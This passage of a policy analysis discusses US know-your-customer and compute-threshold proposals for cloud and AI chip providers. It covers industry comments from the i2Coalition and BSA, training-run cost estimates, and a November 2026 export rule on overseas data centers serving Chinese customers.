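- A customer would count as American if it signed up from a US internet address, gave a US billing address or certified that it was a US person. Any one of these would do, and the provider would not have to ask about the customer's owners.
- A provider could believe what a foreign individual said about their identity unless it had a specific reason not to.
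- A provider would have to ask a foreign company about its owners at least twice around sign-up, and then once a year. Emails would be enough, and the provider would comply even if the company never answered.

These safe harbors would remove nearly all of the cost and most of the legal uncertainty, but also most of the obstacles for hackers. An attacker would need only an American internet address to pass as American. The mass-market exemption is even harder to defend, because the Department was mainly worried about cheap servers that a hacker can quickly replace.

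A compromise would have required mass-market hosts to keep only basic records of payments and internet addresses, so they would not have needed to buy a verification system.

The i2Coalition also asked for a narrower definition of the services covered. It wanted the rule to apply only where customers could run code capable of harming other systems and had complete control over the software. Choosing from a menu of templates or scripts would not count. This definition would sensibly exclude blog-hosting platforms, which the draft might have covered, but it would also exclude proxy services. The Department had good reason to include those, since hackers use them to hide where they are.

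The i2Coalition wanted to let providers rely on an AI training customer's own statement about whether its model met the government's technical conditions. It pointed to federal captioning rules, which let television distributors rely on certificates from the companies that make the programs, unless a distributor knows or should know that a certificate is false. The same approach, with the same exception, seems a good solution for a small AI cloud. The provider could accept a signed statement instead of hiring a specialist to assess the model, but it could not accept one from a customer that rented 10,000 AI chips and claimed to be hosting a blog.

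### What the software industry asked for

BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, asked the Department to implement the two executive orders in separate rules because the AI duties mostly concerned legitimate customers. It accepted that KYC could "play an important role" in overseeing AI if the duties focused on the most capable models.

Separate rules would make it much easier to exempt small hosts from the AI duties. But small hosts would still have to carry out the identity checks, which made up most of the cost.

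BSA wanted the AI duties to apply only above a compute threshold, and suggested 10^26 operations, the figure in Order 14110. Foreign customers who crossed it would report directly to the US government, and the provider would only check that they had done so. BSA argued that providers often don't have the information the draft demanded, such as how a customer protects its model, and that their contracts may forbid them to look. It also argued that the Stored Communications Act bars providers from giving the government customers' records without a subpoena, court order or warrant, with narrow exceptions. If BSA was right about the Act, the AI training report had a legal problem that exempting small firms would not fix.

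Checking for a receipt would cost a small AI cloud provider very little. A dishonest customer might understate what it was doing, but the provider would still know how many chips the customer had rented.

Some of BSA's other requests would help providers of every size. It wanted the rule to let them open accounts while still verifying a customer, keep records for at most 90 days instead of two years, and tell the Department only about significant changes to their customer identification programs instead of certifying them every year. The shorter retention period would weaken the case for collecting the records at all, since an investigation could easily start after the 90 days had passed.

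BSA also proposed automatically exempting providers that met recognized standards, such as International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cybersecurity certifications. A small host would no longer have to wait for the Secretary of Commerce to consult other departments, but it would have to pay for certification, which a large software company is more likely to have already. This exemption might therefore favor large companies more than the Department's version did.

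Amazon's security chief helped write the NSTAC report against the identity checks, and Microsoft belongs to a group that wanted to narrow them. This makes it hard to believe that the Department designed the rule to suit the hyperscalers, although a large company may oppose a cost that would hurt its smaller rivals more. BSA said it was worried about competitors in Europe and Asia that would have no such duties.

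### A threshold in computing power

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the fullest case for a compute threshold in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They proposed that the US government work with industry to set a threshold high enough to spare developers not working on the most advanced models. Above that threshold, providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argued that controlling rented computing power could be more precise than controlling chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

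Renting chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, which gives an idea of who would be affected. This estimate assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022. The run would then take about 69 million chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Chips rented | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
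|---|---|
| 100 | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 8 years |
| 5,000 | 19 months |
| 32,000 | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

A provider with 1,000 of these chips could safely ignore the reporting duty without knowing anything about its customers. The main advantage of a compute threshold for small firms is that they can count their own chips much more easily than they can assess a customer's model.

Some companies much smaller than Amazon could host such a run, though none is small by ordinary standards. CoreWeave, a specialized AI cloud, told investors it had more than 250,000 AI chips in 32 data centers at the end of 2024. That is an average of about 8,000 chips per data center, so a 32,000-chip run would have needed an unusually large site or several sites working together.

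Order 14110's interim test was narrower than the headline number. It also applied only if the customer trained the model on a cluster in a single data center with a top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at their usual 16-bit precision. The 32,000-chip run would not have met the test. Probably only the hyperscalers and a handful of the largest AI clouds would ever have had anything to report.

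A customer could avoid a threshold by splitting its work among providers. If it rented 8,000 chips from each of four providers, each would see a quarter of the run and none would have to report it. Training across several data centers is possible, though harder than training in one. The government could lower the threshold to 10^25 operations to catch each part, but that would cover any provider able to rent out about 3,200 chips for 90 days. BSA's plan would handle this better because the customer would report the total, but a customer that split a run to avoid the threshold might not report it honestly.

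A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as chips get faster, because smaller providers can then reach the same number of operations. If each chip did four times as much work, a 90-day run would need only 8,000 of them. Developers also learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a model the government is worried about may fall below the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that officials would adjust over time. But BSA complained that providers could not plan around changing benchmarks, and the i2Coalition argued that the Department could not legally change the technical conditions without asking for comments first.

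A provider also cannot tell from chip counts and hours whether a customer is training a model, running a chatbot or simulating the weather. BSA admitted that its threshold would cover some harmless customers and miss some powerful smaller models. But an unnecessary report would cost little compared with a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

A threshold would do nothing about hackers, so it could not replace the identity checks in the other half of the 2024 proposal.

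### The export rule of November 2026

In November 2026, the Department adopted a compute threshold in an export control rule on AI chips in overseas data centers (RIN 0694-AK50). The rule does not finalize the 2024 proposal. A small host that serves foreign customers only from servers in the United States appears to have no duties under it.

The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing power was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The new rule partly reverses that position.

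Under the rule, a company needs a license to export advanced AI chips, or transfer them abroad, if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide on applications case by case. If a data center starts serving such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator may need a license too. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

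"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or fewer of Nvidia's newer chips.

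This threshold is far lower than the one in Order 14110. With 760 H100s, a customer would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Many AI clouds that could not host one of the largest training runs could rent 760 chips to a Chinese company. They cannot avoid the rule just by splitting the chips among data centers, because the threshold also covers linked data centers that share work.

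Data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed places. For example, a data center in Malaysia could not treat a customer with an office in Singapore as Singaporean if the customer's ultimate parent was in Beijing. Tracing owners is partly a fixed cost, but a customer renting 760 chips all year at $2 an hour each would pay about $13 million, so the provider should be able to afford the legal work.

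An operator with many smaller customers and no Chinese business may find the cost harder to bear. It would probably still have to check whether some of those customers had the same parent company, and its chip supplier might demand proof of the check. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese and other listed companies from the rest. A company with only one cluster would find that difficult.

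The rule also requires licenses for sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American startup building a data center in Malaysia would qualify for the same exemption as Amazon, while a local competitor would need a license. Wang (2026) had predicted in August, in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, that limits on remote access might mean more compliance work for operators in Southeast Asia.

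The rule took effect on publication, which Morrison Foerster dates to 19 November 2026. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue, or they may "face future export restrictions". News reports differed on when the rule took effect, and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gave a delay of 90 days.

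### KYC as a condition of getting chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, had already made KYC a condition of some export licenses. The company receiving the chips must have "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access to them. The license applicant must also list any remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. In effect, cloud companies of any size must identify their customers if they want the chips, but the rule doesn't affect hosts that never buy them.

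The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further, controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). It applied to models with unpublished weights that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. In some cases, cloud providers were supposed to ask whether a customer meant to export its model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Commerce Department never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

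Smaller AI clouds had no chance to comment before the November rule took effect. The Department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip that step (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Agencies generally have to analyze the effect on small businesses only when the law requires them to publish a proposal for comment first, so the Department probably did not have to do that analysis here. Companies can still send comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers.
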